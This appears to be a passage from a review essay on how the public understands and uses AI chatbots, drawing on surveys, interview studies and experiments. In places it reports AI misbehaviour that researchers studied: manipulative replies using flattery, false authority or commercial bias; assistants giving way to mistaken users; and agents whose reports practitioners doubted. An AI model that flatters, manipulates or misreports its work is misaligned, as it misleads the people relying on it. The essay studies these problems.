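The question tested whether people knew the meaning of a word, so it doesn't show, as Mishra suggests, that half the public doesn't know AI can make things up. A retired plumber who has caught ChatGPT inventing a part number knows that it can, whatever he thinks "hallucinate" means. Some of the 51% who picked the right definition will also have done so by luck or by elimination.

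The result also depends heavily on how the question is asked. *Bospar survey finds Americans confused about AI & brands* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports a poll that asked 1,021 adults about a wrong answer that an AI gives confidently. Only 23% identified it as a hallucination, while 26% blamed bad data and 30% blamed a coding error or a filtering rule. Bospar is a public relations agency that can use such findings to sell its services, and it drafted the questions with the help of several AI models. Marking "bad data" as wrong is also harsh, since a model that has learned from false text may well repeat it. Respondents who blamed bad data or faulty code still knew that the answer was wrong.

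AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), which surveyed a probability-based panel in July and August, found that only 20% of adults said it is easy to verify whether information from AI is accurate. This suggests that many people are wary of AI answers, even if they couldn't define a hallucination.

### Confidence and test scores

Many people are more confident in their knowledge of AI than their test results justify. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes an online survey of 5,154 adult volunteers in July 2026. In it, 59% of respondents said they understand the basics of how AI works, up from 50% in late 2024. Respondents then judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, and got 48% right on average. Daily users averaged 49%, though 82% of them said they understand the basics.

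Katherine Ognyanova, who co-wrote the study, concluded that use seems to increase confidence faster than knowledge. A single survey can't establish that, because people who were already confident may have been more likely to become daily users. Still, daily users scored about the same as everyone else, so daily use had not given them a noticeably better grasp of these statements. It also made no difference to how people answered Searchlight's question about what a chatbot does.

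The 48% is harder to interpret. Someone who guessed on every statement would average 50%, but respondents in the late 2024 wave could also answer "not sure", which scored no points. If the 2026 wave kept that option, an average of 48% could mean that people knew a fair amount and answered "not sure" to the rest.

The earlier wave also had a flaw in its scoring. It asked people whether eight statements were accurate, and three of them were. Rutgers' *Survey Highlights an Emerging Divide Over Artificial Intelligence in the U.S* put 27% of people in a low-knowledge group with up to two correct answers, 51% in a medium group with three or four, and 23% in a high group with five or more. Someone who called every statement inaccurate would have scored five and joined the high group.

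Knowledge of AI vocabulary varies more with age than with use. YouGov (2026) asked 1,000 Americans in April what "LLM" stands for, and 34% correctly answered "large language model", while 48% weren't sure. Among daily users, 41% answered correctly, compared with 60% of Generation Z and 18% of baby boomers. Mishra found that the youngest adults and frequent users were also the most likely to know how AI learns to write. Since young people use chatbots more, age may explain much of the users' advantage on both questions.

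### What people picture, and how clever they think it is

Another problem with questions about "AI" in general is that people picture different things. Gottfried and colleagues asked Americans to name, in their own words, the first type of AI that comes to mind. In response, 29% named chatbots, including people who gave a brand such as ChatGPT, and 8% named robots or science fiction, including people who mentioned films such as *The Terminator*. Another 7% named images and videos, 6% named generative AI and language models, and 3% named search engines. A further 4% gave a negative opinion instead of a type, and 8% gave no answer.

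An open question like this one measures what people think of first and reveals little about what they know. Since 87% of adults had heard of chatbots, at least 58% had heard of them but gave a different answer or left the box empty. Surveys on "AI" can therefore be misread, because a person who thinks first of robots might agree that programmers write the rules while picturing a factory arm.

In January 2025, SSRS interviewed 500 users of language models from its random panel for Elon University, in a survey that named the products. Of these users, 49% thought the models they use are smarter than themselves, with 26% saying "a lot smarter" and 23% "a little smarter". Another 18% thought the models were about as smart as themselves, and the remaining third thought them less smart or didn't know. Thirty percent of women said "a lot smarter", compared with 20% of men. College graduates were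 more likely than others to call the models a lot less smart.

The 49% is a poor example of naivety, though it is sometimes cited as one, because "smarter" has no fixed meaning here. A model that writes in dozens of languages and knows some pharmacology has broader knowledge than nearly everyone, even if it gets a simple question wrong. Lin describes a system that finds and reads scientific papers. It reached 85.2% precision on questions about them, compared with 73.8% for specialists with doctoral-level training, full internet access and up to a week to answer. The users in the Elon survey had weaker systems than those of late 2026, so the same belief is easier to defend now.

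Some of Elon's respondents may also have been thinking of other products. In the same survey, 65% said they had held a spoken conversation with a language model, but fourteen months later, only 15% of past-week users told Ipsos they had ever spoken with AI in this way. Some people in the Elon survey were probably counting Siri or Alexa, which at the time mostly ran on older technology.

Lin distinguishes competence at tasks from agency, which means having beliefs and intentions of one's own, and argues that fluent writing is evidence only of competence. Verasight's *People are not convinced AI assistants have intentions* comes closer to testing whether people attribute agency to AI assistants. In September 2025, 37% of 353 adults said their main assistant probably or definitely has intentions, 47% said it probably or definitely doesn't, and 16% weren't sure. With so few respondents, the ten-point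 gap could be due to chance.

The Elon survey mostly asked how a model seems or acts. Of users, 40% said the model they use most acts as if it understands them at least some of the time, and 24% said it seems to express hope. People can say this about a chatbot, as they can about a cartoon character, without believing it has a mind. The words people choose when they describe assistants freely may mislead in the same way. Interviews in CNTI's *Where Information Comes From* show that people use "thinking" and "reading" because they lack other terms.

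### Which mistakes matter

Mishra suspects that people who think a chatbot retrieves verified facts will trust its answers too much. This is reasonable, but the published results don't test it. A test would compare how often people who chose the database answer check what a chatbot tells them with how often other people do. The results do show that a person can know about hallucinations without knowing how a model works. Since 51% of adults knew what the word means and only 28% chose the next-words answer, at least 23% knew the word but didn't choose that answer.

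The most harmful mistake a user can make is to assume that a source must exist because the assistant named it. A lawyer who does this may anger a judge by citing a case that doesn't exist, and a patient may take an invented study to a doctor. Users can avoid this by opening the source and checking whether it supports the claim. This works equally well whether they think the assistant looks up answers in a database or predicts words. It is also useful when the assistant has searched the web, because a real page may not contain what the answer attributes to it.

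A company's assistant can misstate the company's own rules, so it is also a mistake to assume that it can only repeat them, as a script would. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for false information from its chatbot and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot itself could be responsible. The customer was compensated, but only after bringing a legal claim.

People who misunderstand what a chatbot remembers can lose privacy. Lin distinguishes between what the model learned in training, which is stored in its weights, what is in the current conversation, and what the company stores elsewhere, such as chat logs and user profiles. Someone who hears that a model doesn't learn while it is answering may wrongly conclude that nobody keeps the conversation. Others correct an error and expect the assistant to get it right next week, which it will do only if the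 product saves the correction and gives it to the model again. The Searchlight questions Mishra analysed don't cover any of this, but 71% of Americans told Pew Research Center, more generally, that the growing use of AI will make their personal information less secure.

People who think of an assistant as a lookup service may also ask too little of it. They might use it to check opening hours but never think to give it three conflicting quotes from roofers and ask what each leaves out, because no database would contain the answer. How often this happens is unknown. Looking up information is the most common use in the surveys, but this could be because the belief holds people back or because looking things up is what they need most.

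It makes little practical difference whether someone knows what "LLM" stands for, can define a hallucination or says that the assistant "thinks". Not every unchecked answer matters either. *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (Washington AI Network, 2026) reports a Morning Consult poll from late May in which more than a quarter of Americans had acted on an AI answer in the past week without checking it. That is about four in ten users, if SSRS was right that 65% of Americans used AI in a week that month. Many of them presumably wanted help with something minor, such as cooking rice or choosing a film. But about as many people in the same poll had used AI for medical information that week, and in Elon's survey 23% of users said that relying on a language model had led them to make a significant mistake or a bad decision. People can report only the mistakes they discovered,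 so measuring how readily they accept a false answer requires an experiment in which the researchers know which answers are false.

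## Interviews and observations of how people explain and use chatbots

An interviewer can ask people to explain a chatbot in their own words, follow up on vague answers and watch them use it. Because these studies have few participants, they can't show how common an idea is, but they can establish that some people hold it and suggest how it affects what they do.

### Magic, a super searcher or a statistical imitator

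*"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with 19 users in July and August 2023. Most used only GPT-3.5, an older ChatGPT model that answered from its training without searching the web. Participants talked through at least three of their own conversations, then drew a diagram of what they thought happens between a question and its answer.

Four of them described something like magic, in which a message goes in and an answer comes out. Eight pictured a super searcher that picks out keywords, looks them up on the internet or in a database, and combines what it finds. Six described what the researchers call a stochastic parrot, a statistical imitator that produces a reply word by word from patterns it has learned.

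Everyone who described a statistical imitator had a technical background, but of the nine participants with such a background, two described magic and one a super searcher. One woman without technical training called the process a black box, even though she used ChatGPT daily and had also tried Bard, Bing Chat and Claude. Similarly, regular users in the Searchlight poll were no better than other people at saying what a chatbot does.

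The same woman said, "I never thought about that before". People usually produce a drawing when asked for one, so a weakness of the method is that some of these ideas may have formed during the interview.

The number of mental models researchers find also depends on what they ask. When Zhang and colleagues asked how ChatGPT improves, eight people thought it used their messages only to judge whether its answers were good, while ten thought the messages became training material. *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (2025) reports four mental models from 21 interviews about where data goes when a chatbot works with add-ons.

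People who thought training used their messages only as ratings found it hard to imagine that a model might repeat their personal details to someone else. ChatGPT had a setting to keep conversations out of training, but 14 of the 19 participants, most of them at least weekly users, had not heard of it.

### When the answer is wrong

Zhan, Xu and colleagues interviewed 12 people in Britain and the United States in January and February 2024 about false or misleading answers from ChatGPT (*Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, 2025). The interviewees included a chef, a solicitor, a civil servant and a retired man. All came from a survey of 220 people who had already said they received deceptive answers, so the study can't show how many users notice such answers. "Deceptive" was also a broad term, and the most common complaint in the survey was that answers were too simple.

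Interviewees had the most trouble with answers that mixed true and made-up information. A marketing manager asked for the leading figures in her field and got a list that mixed real people with nonexistent ones. Half of the interviewees couldn't explain why ChatGPT does this. Three others thought it tries to give an answer that sounds right whatever the question, which is close to the truth.

Only the solicitor said he checked nearly every answer in detail. For nine of the others, it depended on how much was at stake. But even he admitted that he would take the response "as the truth" on unfamiliar subjects, where people need an assistant more and find its errors harder to spot.

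Few of them thought ChatGPT was lying. Nine said it has no consciousness and so can't deceive anyone on purpose, and an engineer said, "I take it as incompetence." Eight held its developers responsible. The chef, who felt she was missing much of what ChatGPT could do, said there was "nothing wrong with the machine" and blamed herself.

People may react differently when an answer makes no sense. In *How do people react to ChatGPT's unpredictable behavior?* (Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro, 2025), 20 people used ChatGPT 3.5 and received meaningless replies. Participants who had a computer science background or had used language models consistently saw the replies as errors. Novices thought the model was acting on its own. It had seemed like a polite helper, but now seemed like an obscure "alien" or a human-like being that might be hostile to humanity, which some participants found unsettling.

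Experience alone was enough for people to recognise a fault here, even though it had not given Zhang's daily user a clear idea of how ChatGPT works. People apparently learn that chatbots break down without learning why. Another possible explanation is that people who find such replies sinister stop using chatbots before they become experienced. Either way, the finding applies to obvious nonsense, not to believable false answers, which do not shock novices in the same way.

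### What people do while they use one

Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 students at King's College London use Copilot in Microsoft's Edge browser, when Copilot still ran on GPT-4. The students had used other assistants but not Copilot. They thought aloud while they looked up the health effects of a cooking ingredient and planned a day out.

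Participants most often saw Copilot as a search engine that summarises its results. That was nearly right, because Copilot based its replies on a Bing search. They widely agreed that it chose results by popularity, but disagreed about what popularity meant. Some thought it counted clicks, some that it took the top results from a search engine, and some that it used whatever most sources repeated. One thought it learned from other users' ratings.

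Participants' ideas about how Copilot works shaped how they wrote to it. Some gave as much detail as possible, while others kept requests short because they believed Copilot would miss details in long ones. They had learned these habits by trial and error, from friends and on social media, and nobody mentioned guidance from the companies. When Copilot failed to find what they wanted, they often blamed their own wording.

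References made participants less careful. One asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme, and Copilot cited a website about how to talk to someone in distress, which used "thyme" as part of an acronym. The participant noticed only after opening the link and being asked what the site was about. Participants didn't open most references because seeing them was reassuring enough. One student said, "I don't want to spend more time on it." People are probably even less careful at home, without a researcher beside them.

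Students who wanted to check an answer often used a search engine. Searching can reveal an invented fact, but it may also lead them to the same mistaken page the assistant used.

Chat histories show how people use chatbots when no researcher is watching. In *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed the complete histories of 36 undergraduates at an American university, who were paid $10 each to share them. The histories contained 10,536 messages in 1,631 conversations between December 2022 and January 2024, or about six messages per conversation. The students asked for help with coursework, code and job applications, and had ChatGPT reword their own writing. Use fell during university holidays.

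When ChatGPT was wrong, some students argued with it. One wrote, "You're wrong, fix it immediately". Ammari and colleagues found that apologies from ChatGPT were the strongest predictor of heavier use the following week. A week with one standard deviation more apologies than average tended to be followed by a week with about 31 more interactions. When students had to rephrase more of their requests in a week, they tended to use ChatGPT less afterwards.

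The researchers conclude that students find it rewarding when ChatGPT admits a mistake and fixes it. That may be true, but heavy assignment periods could also explain the result, as the researchers acknowledge. A student halfway through a difficult statistics assignment will both correct ChatGPT more often and return to it the next week. The researchers also tested dozens of message types on only 36 students, which makes chance findings more likely. And an apology doesn't prove that the next answer was right, since assistants sometimes give way to users who are mistaken.

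Zhan's interviews seem to show the opposite, since eight of the 12 people said they used ChatGPT less for a task after it misled them. But both findings can be true, because someone may stop asking for references and keep using the assistant for everything else. People's accounts of their habits may also differ from their actual use.

### One false answer, three users

Suppose three people own the same model of washing machine, and each machine shows fault code E18. Each person asks an assistant what the code means. Without searching, the assistant replies that the door lock has worn out and refers them to page 41 of the manual. The code actually means a blocked drain filter, and the manual has only 36 pages.

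Ruth thinks of the assistant as magic. She has no idea how it could go wrong, so no part of the reply looks more doubtful to her than the rest. She orders a door lock. When the new lock makes no difference, she decides the assistant is no good with washing machines and doesn't ask it about them again.

Colin pictures the assistant as a super searcher. The page number reassures him because he assumes the assistant found it in the manual. He buys a lock too. When the repair fails, he suspects his question was too vague and asks again with the model number. The extra detail may lead the assistant to search this time and find the right answer, but otherwise it may repeat the same mistake in more detail.

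Amir thinks of the assistant as a statistical imitator. He knows a model can invent details like page numbers, so he opens the manual, sees that there is no page 41 and looks up the code. His idea can also mislead him. If the assistant had read the manual, he might have dismissed a correct answer as a guess.

Colin's behaviour has the most support in the research, since Seymour's students trusted references they hadn't opened and blamed their own wording. Ruth's and Amir's reactions are plausible guesses. *Understanding the Role of Mental Models in User Interaction with an Adaptive Dialog Agent* (2025) found that users had conflicting ideas about a system for finding information, and that the accuracy of those ideas directly affected how well they did. Adapting the system to what users already believed also improved results. An assistant that opened the manual before answering would help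 Colin without teaching him anything about language models.

### Flattery and persuasion

A reply can also mislead by steering the user. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people eleven situations, each with a manipulative reply and a neutral one. Participants readily noticed false claims to authority, commercial bias, intrusive questions and unjustified agreement. Flattery, politeness and long-windedness resemble a chatbot's usual style, and participants often missed them, especially if they were focused on a task or doubted their own judgement.

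Most participants resisted the manipulation they recognised, but a smaller group accepted or preferred it because it was comforting, convenient or entertaining. Participants blamed the companies, the model or the users. They could compare each manipulative reply with a neutral one, which people can't do in an ordinary conversation, so people probably notice less manipulation in everyday use.

Interviews in two countries for CNTI's *Chatbot Experience* help explain why people do not notice flattery from chatbots. People liked chatbots partly because they were encouraging and upbeat. They also said they worried about privacy, but their behaviour did not strongly reflect this. Similarly, at King's College, one student realised only when asked about privacy that a request for halal restaurants could reveal their religion.

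### Agents are harder to explain

An agent may take dozens of steps that the user never sees, so people have less evidence for explaining how it works. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), 31 people thought aloud while trying typical advertised tasks with two commercial agents, Operator and Manus. Several usability problems recurred.

Some research on how people understand agents involves participants who know more about technology than most. The blog post *Designing Agentic Systems with People in Mind* (2025) discusses a study of what users know, and want to know, about a chatbot that acts as an agent. All 24 participants came from a large international technology company.

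Even people who make software for a living struggle to follow what agents do. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), almost half of the software practitioners interviewed described only a partial understanding of their agents' behaviour, or none. In the paper's survey, 73% claimed full understanding, yet 63% had doubted whether an agent had done what it reported. The gap between the survey and interview results may arise because interviewers can test a claim of understanding with follow-up questions. The two samples may also have differed, but the gap resembles the overconfidence that the Rutgers survey found. Non-specialists are unlikely to understand agents better than these practitioners do.

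### Older people, manual workers and poorer countries

Older adults in a focus group for *We need to avail ourselves of GenAI to enhance knowledge distribution* (2025) distinguished AI, which they saw as a practical tool for daily tasks and safety, from generative AI, which seemed more human-like and intellectually powerful. Seymour's much younger students made a different distinction. They called Copilot AI but generally thought of the software that picks TikTok videos as "an algorithm".

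The older participants varied widely in experience, so age is not a reliable measure of skill. One regularly used Claude, Perplexity and ChatGPT, but worried that growing comfortable with AI would make vulnerable people less vigilant.

The chef in Zhan's study is the only participant mentioned here with a clearly manual job, and one chef's experience can't represent that of warehouse staff or cleaners. Students are much better represented. The studies by Zhan, Seymour and Ammari all took place in Britain or the United States, so they provide little evidence about, for example, a market trader in Lagos who uses an assistant through WhatsApp and speaks to it in a second language.

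### Friends who had never heard of ChatGPT

People who work in technology often judge public awareness by what their friends say. In a 2023 *Ask HN* thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News, the user freelanddev described a smart white-collar friend who had never heard of ChatGPT, and asked whether people in tech were in an echo chamber. The thread drew 731 comments. One commenter wrote that everyone they had talked to thought of ChatGPT as "Cleverbot 2.0", a reference to an older chatbot.

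Such stories have some value because they include people whom researchers miss, and because a friend isn't trying to impress an interviewer. Zhang and colleagues mostly chose weekly users, and someone who had never heard of ChatGPT could not have taken part.

The friends in these programmers' stories tend to be educated and comfortable with computers, so if even they haven't heard of a tool, awareness among everyone else is probably lower. But people rarely start a thread to report that a friend has heard of ChatGPT, so the stories exaggerate ignorance. If 90% of people know the name, someone with 20 randomly chosen friends has an 88% chance of having at least one who doesn't. Even if 99% know it, the chance is 18%, enough for thousands of forum members to have such a story.

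The story may have been unremarkable in 2023, when most Americans had never used ChatGPT. It no longer describes the public, since surveys show that 90% of American adults had heard of ChatGPT by May 2026. Most adults still hadn't heard of Claude that month, so a similar story about Claude would have been typical.

The commenter who mentioned Cleverbot also found technically minded people mostly indifferent to the technology. Most American adults now use AI in a given week, so most of the public isn't indifferent. But roughly three in ten adults don't use chatbots and cite lack of interest as a major reason, so a programmer could easily have several friends who don't care.

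## Experiments on what untrained people get from capable assistants

Researchers can use experiments to measure how much of a model's ability reaches the person using it. They can also randomly assign people stronger or weaker models and compare the results. Most of the studies so far used models from 2023 to 2025, and much stronger models have been released since. The newest models named in these studies are GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025, while ChatGPT now runs on GPT-6.

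### Medical questions

Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* (2026) describes a randomised trial published in *Nature Medicine*. Researchers led by the Oxford Internet Institute worked with doctors to draw up ten medical test cases. People who asked an AI about symptoms made no better decisions than people who used other methods, such as an ordinary internet search. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) cites what appears to be the same trial as finding that people with a language model identified the relevant conditions less accurately than a control group using their usual resources.

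A result like this could mean that the models give poor advice, or that good advice gets lost in the conversation. The models are at least partly to blame. HealthCapital's *Too Cautious for the Healthcare System* describes a test of successive ChatGPT models without users. For each case, the model had to choose between emergency care, a medical evaluation and self-treatment. The best model was right 74% of the time, so even someone who described their symptoms perfectly and followed its advice would have gone wrong about a quarter of the time. Accuracy had barely improved since GPT-4.

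Matching an internet search can also count as a success. In the randomised trials in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025), which involved 2,858 people, talking to a chatbot taught people as much about political issues as searching did. The medical result sounds worse mainly because people expect more from a system with so much medical knowledge.

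### The same questions with and without a user

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) compared models alone, people alone and people using a model on the same 396 exam questions. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that developers often use to compare models, and covered mathematics, physics and moral judgement. The main study had 650 online workers, who earned a ten-cent bonus for each correct answer. They had to send the chatbot at least one message per question but could otherwise use it as they liked. About half tried each question alone before using the chatbot.

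Each worker got either GPT-4o, then a strong model, or Llama-3.1-8b, a much smaller one from Meta. When the researchers entered the full questions themselves, GPT-4o scored 25 points higher than Llama on average. When the workers asked the questions, GPT-4o's lead shrank to nine points among those who used the chatbot from the start, and to five among those who had first tried the question themselves. In mathematics, workers did better with GPT-4o than on their own, but worse than GPT-4o did alone.

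In one question, for example, a number rounded to the nearest hundred is 500, and the task is to pick which of 458, 463, 547 and 559 it could not have been. Someone who leaves out the four options when asking the assistant may get a correct explanation of rounding but no answer they can use.

Chang and colleagues looked closely at conversations that ended in a wrong answer even though the model, when given the full question, had got it right 50 times out of 50. They used another copy of GPT-4o to sort these conversations by what the chatbot had told the user:

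| What the chatbot gave the user | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 36% | 23% |
| A wrong answer | 21% | 43% |
| No clear answer | 43% | 34% |

People sometimes rejected a correct answer, but more often they never received one. In 69% of these GPT-4o conversations, the user's opening request did not closely restate the question. Many users asked something related but different, often leaving out information needed for a calculation.

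Some people also correctly answered questions that a model alone almost always got wrong. In nearly half of these conversations, the chatbot had given them the correct answer, so the way they asked apparently helped. In the rest, people either noticed the mistake or guessed correctly from only four options. Llama made more mistakes than GPT-4o, so people had more to correct. People using Llama did better than Llama alone on 44% of questions and worse on 39%, compared with 15% and 57% for GPT-4o.

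Using a chatbot still helped overall. People who had first answered alone corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed 10% of their right ones to wrong ones. At those rates, someone who gets half the questions right alone would get 72% right with a chatbot.

Testing assistants on simulated users would be cheaper for developers, but Chang and colleagues found that a model playing the user made too few of the mistakes people make, which made the results look too good. Training the model on real conversations from the study brought its results closer to those of real people, but the match was still only moderate.

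### Telling right answers from wrong ones

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested 301 people on answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and the small version of GPT-4o. Participants read a question and the model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the probability the model had assigned to its answer, which users don't normally see.

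For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models' own probabilities were higher for the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time. People's estimates were higher for the right answer only about 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. People were also too confident overall on the multiple-choice questions.

The explanations gave people little help. For the multiple-choice questions, the model picked an answer first and then wrote an explanation supporting it, so wrong answers came with arguments too. People trusted GPT-3.5's long explanations (a median of 115 words) more than its short ones (34 words), but the extra length didn't make them any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They were no worse at it when the reply was about nine words long and gave only the answer and how sure the model was.

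People did respond when the model said "I am not sure". When the researchers kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's own probability, people's estimates improved. Their own answers did not, because most people didn't know enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. At home, someone who doubts an answer can look in the manual or ask a pharmacist, so an honest warning is probably more useful there.

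Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, and the models answered only 50% to 63% correctly. People's trust would look more reasonable on the easier questions that make up much of everyday use. The experiment is better evidence that people can't pick out the wrong answers than of how much they overrate assistants in general.

### Guessing what else an assistant can do

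Nobody can test an assistant on everything, so people decide what else to use it for based on a few answers. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied this by asking people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then showed participants how the model had answered a different question and let them revise their estimate. The dataset contains 18,972 such judgements across 79 kinds of task.

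For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people saw no connection and kept their estimate of the model's chances of answering the second question correctly. Mistakes affected people's estimates more than successes did. Software trained on the survey predicted that a wrong answer would change someone's estimate 46% of the time, and a right answer 32%. In one example, failing a basic question about colour lowered people's estimate of a model's chances on a hard chemistry question, but passing it raised the estimate only a little.

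This is a sensible way to judge a person, but a model's abilities don't cluster the way a person's do. Llama-2 70B, a 2023 model from Meta, correctly worked out a quantity in economics but failed at basic arithmetic. It tracked players swapping positions in one football puzzle but failed on a nearly identical one. In each case, seeing the correct answer made people more confident that the model would get the other question right. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found a similar habit in a laboratory experiment on decisions, where people's predictions of GPT-4o's choices were closer to human choices than to the model's actual choices.

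A more capable model can give someone worse results. In a case adapted from Vafa and colleagues, a student has ten problems in arithmetic, ten in single-variable calculus and ten in multivariable calculus. The weaker model can do only arithmetic. The student notices this, gives it only the arithmetic problems, and gets ten right answers and no wrong ones. The stronger model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. The student assumes it can do all mathematics, gives it all 30 problems, and gets 20 right answers and ten wrong ones. If mistakes do serious harm, the weaker model is the better choice, even though the stronger one can do everything the weaker one can.

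The evidence that this happens with real models is weaker. Vafa and colleagues scored eight models on how well people's confidence would match their performance. GPT-4 came first when right and wrong answers counted equally, and last when each wrong answer counted 99 times as much as a right one. But under the second weighting, the scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392. They came from a sample of 500 pairs of questions, and software had predicted people's confidence. On questions the model got wrong, the predicted confidence that it would succeed was in effect a little over 60%, whether the model was GPT-4 or a far weaker one. It is safer to conclude that GPT-4 made fewer mistakes but that people were no better at foreseeing them.

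### What people think of an assistant after using it

People who can't easily spot an assistant's mistakes may also be poor judges of how well it has served them. In *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) had online workers chat with one of six models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The workers did not know which model they had. They could talk about anything they liked, usually for about ten minutes. An AI interviewer then asked them about the conversation, and the researchers kept 1,206 sessions.

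Liu and colleagues concluded that users found all six models mediocre, in contrast to the high scores such models get in exams, but users gave an average rating of 4.58 out of 5 when the interviewer asked for one. The conclusion was based on users' written comments, which a language model scored as bad (1), mediocre (2) or good (3). General impressions averaged 1.97, compared with 2.60 for how well the assistants understood requests and 2.29 for how well they met people's needs. Users' real opinion probably lies somewhere between the ratings and the comment scores, since a satisfied user may write a lukewarm comment and a paid worker may give five out of five to be polite. The workers are also a poor sample of the public, because more than four in five had a degree.

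The participants' complaints are more useful than either score. Several found the chatbots too wordy, although long explanations had made the participants in Steyvers's study more confident. Others asked for internet access and pictures, which the researchers' chat window apparently lacked but ChatGPT's free plan now includes.

Advance publicity affects ratings too. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 online workers one of six models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4. Each worker first saw a page introducing the model. In two thirds of cases, the page described a better or worse model than the real one. The workers then recreated an image, wrote a message for a job application and made up funny acronyms.

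Workers who expected a better model than they got rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 before using it, compared with 4.79 among those who expected a worse one. Using the model narrowed this gap but did not close it, and the description influenced frequent chatbot users just as much as other workers. The quality of the work depended on which model they actually used. The description had no clear effect on quality, though the study was too small to rule out a modest one. GPT-5 scored the work, and its agreement with human raters was about as low as their agreement with each other.

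Workers' opinions of a model rose when it exceeded their expectations or when they felt more capable using it. The quality of their work made no clear difference. Someone who calls a new version much better may therefore be partly repeating the announcement.

### What people gain from a newer model

Workers in Morabito's study wrote better messages and acronyms with the stronger models, so people can benefit from an upgrade without knowing they have it. How much they benefit also depends on how they use the model. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) tested this in December 2023 with 1,893 people and two OpenAI image models, DALL-E 2 and its successor DALL-E 3. Participants did not know which model they were using and had 25 minutes to recreate a picture in at least ten attempts. The best fifth earned an $8 bonus.

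People using DALL-E 3 got closer to the target picture than people using DALL-E 2. When the researchers ran the requests written for DALL-E 2 through DALL-E 3, they got 51% of the improvement. The other 49% came from people at every skill level changing their requests to suit the newer model, mostly by trial and error.

For a third group, GPT-4 rewrote each request before it reached DALL-E 3, without the participants' knowledge and usually adding detail. This removed 58% of the improvement. Added detail is unhelpful when the aim is to copy a particular picture, but someone who wants a cheerful birthday card might like it.

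Jahani and colleagues also offer a formula for the quality of a result, 1 − e^(−θsx), where θ is the model's ability, s the user's skill and x the effort they put into the request. If each unit of effort subtracts k from the user's benefit, their best choice of effort is ln(θs/k)/(θs). By this formula, a better model increases the best effort only while θs is less than about 2.7k, though the researchers argue that better models encourage people to put in more effort. For a user with s = 1 and k = 0.05, doubling θ from 0.5 to 1 cuts the best effort from 4.6 to 3.0, while quality still rises from 0.90 to 0.95. People who only need something good enough may use a better model mainly to save effort. The bonus discouraged that in the experiment, but people at home have no such reason to keep trying.

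### Teaching people, or changing the assistant

No published trial appears to have taught members of the general public to use new chatbot features. The closest trials involve students or teach caution.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reviews a trial in which 95 undergraduates studied construction engineering from lecture slides alone, with an AI assistant, or with the assistant and a structured guide to prompting it. They then took a test without AI. Students with the guide scored 0.86 standard deviations higher than those with slides alone, enough to put an average student ahead of about 80% of the slides group. Students with the assistant but no guide scored only 0.09 standard deviations higher. The trial was small, so the true benefit of the guide could easily be half as large.

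That trial measured what students had learned, which can differ greatly from what they can do with AI. Another trial in the same review involved 69 children and teenagers. Those who could use Codex, an OpenAI coding model, did far better at programming exercises than those who couldn't, but no better on a test taken without it straight afterwards.

In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues (2025) tested two short lessons about asking ChatGPT health questions. The participants, Australian adults who had used ChatGPT and had no university education, were closer to the general public. In riskier situations, people who had watched an animation rated their intention to ask ChatGPT at 2.42 out of 5, compared with 2.69 for those who had seen a set of images. These are stated intentions, and people may act differently when they are worried.

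The trial *From Autopilot to Co-Pilot*, due to end on December 18, 2026, should add better evidence. It randomly assigns students to work without AI, with AI alone, with AI and training in prompting, or with AI and both the training and incentives.

Developers can also build the guidance into the assistant. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) reports a trial that Google's health app offered to 5,960 American adults. Some got a plain chatbot, and others got one of two agents that guided them step by step through preparing for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians judged the agents' conversations more complete, better suited to each patient, and about as safe as the plain chatbot's. People who used an agent were more likely to feel ready for the appointment and to know what they wanted to ask. They answered right after the conversation,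 so the results don't show whether the appointments went better. Still, an agent that asks the questions addresses the problem Chang and colleagues found, because users no longer have to know which details matter.

### From the laboratory to the home

Someone at home asking about their own stomach ache knows when it started and can answer a follow-up question, which a participant reading about an invented patient may be unable to do. But the writer of a test case has already picked out the facts that matter, while a real patient may not think to mention a new medicine. A stronger model can ask about medicines, but it can't use a fact the person never provides.

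Participants are also paid to keep trying, and few people would otherwise spend 25 minutes and ten attempts on a picture. Morabito's workers had each completed more than 100 earlier online studies, so they were presumably more comfortable with unfamiliar software than many users. On the other hand, regular users have months to learn what their assistant does well, while most of these experiments lasted less than an hour.

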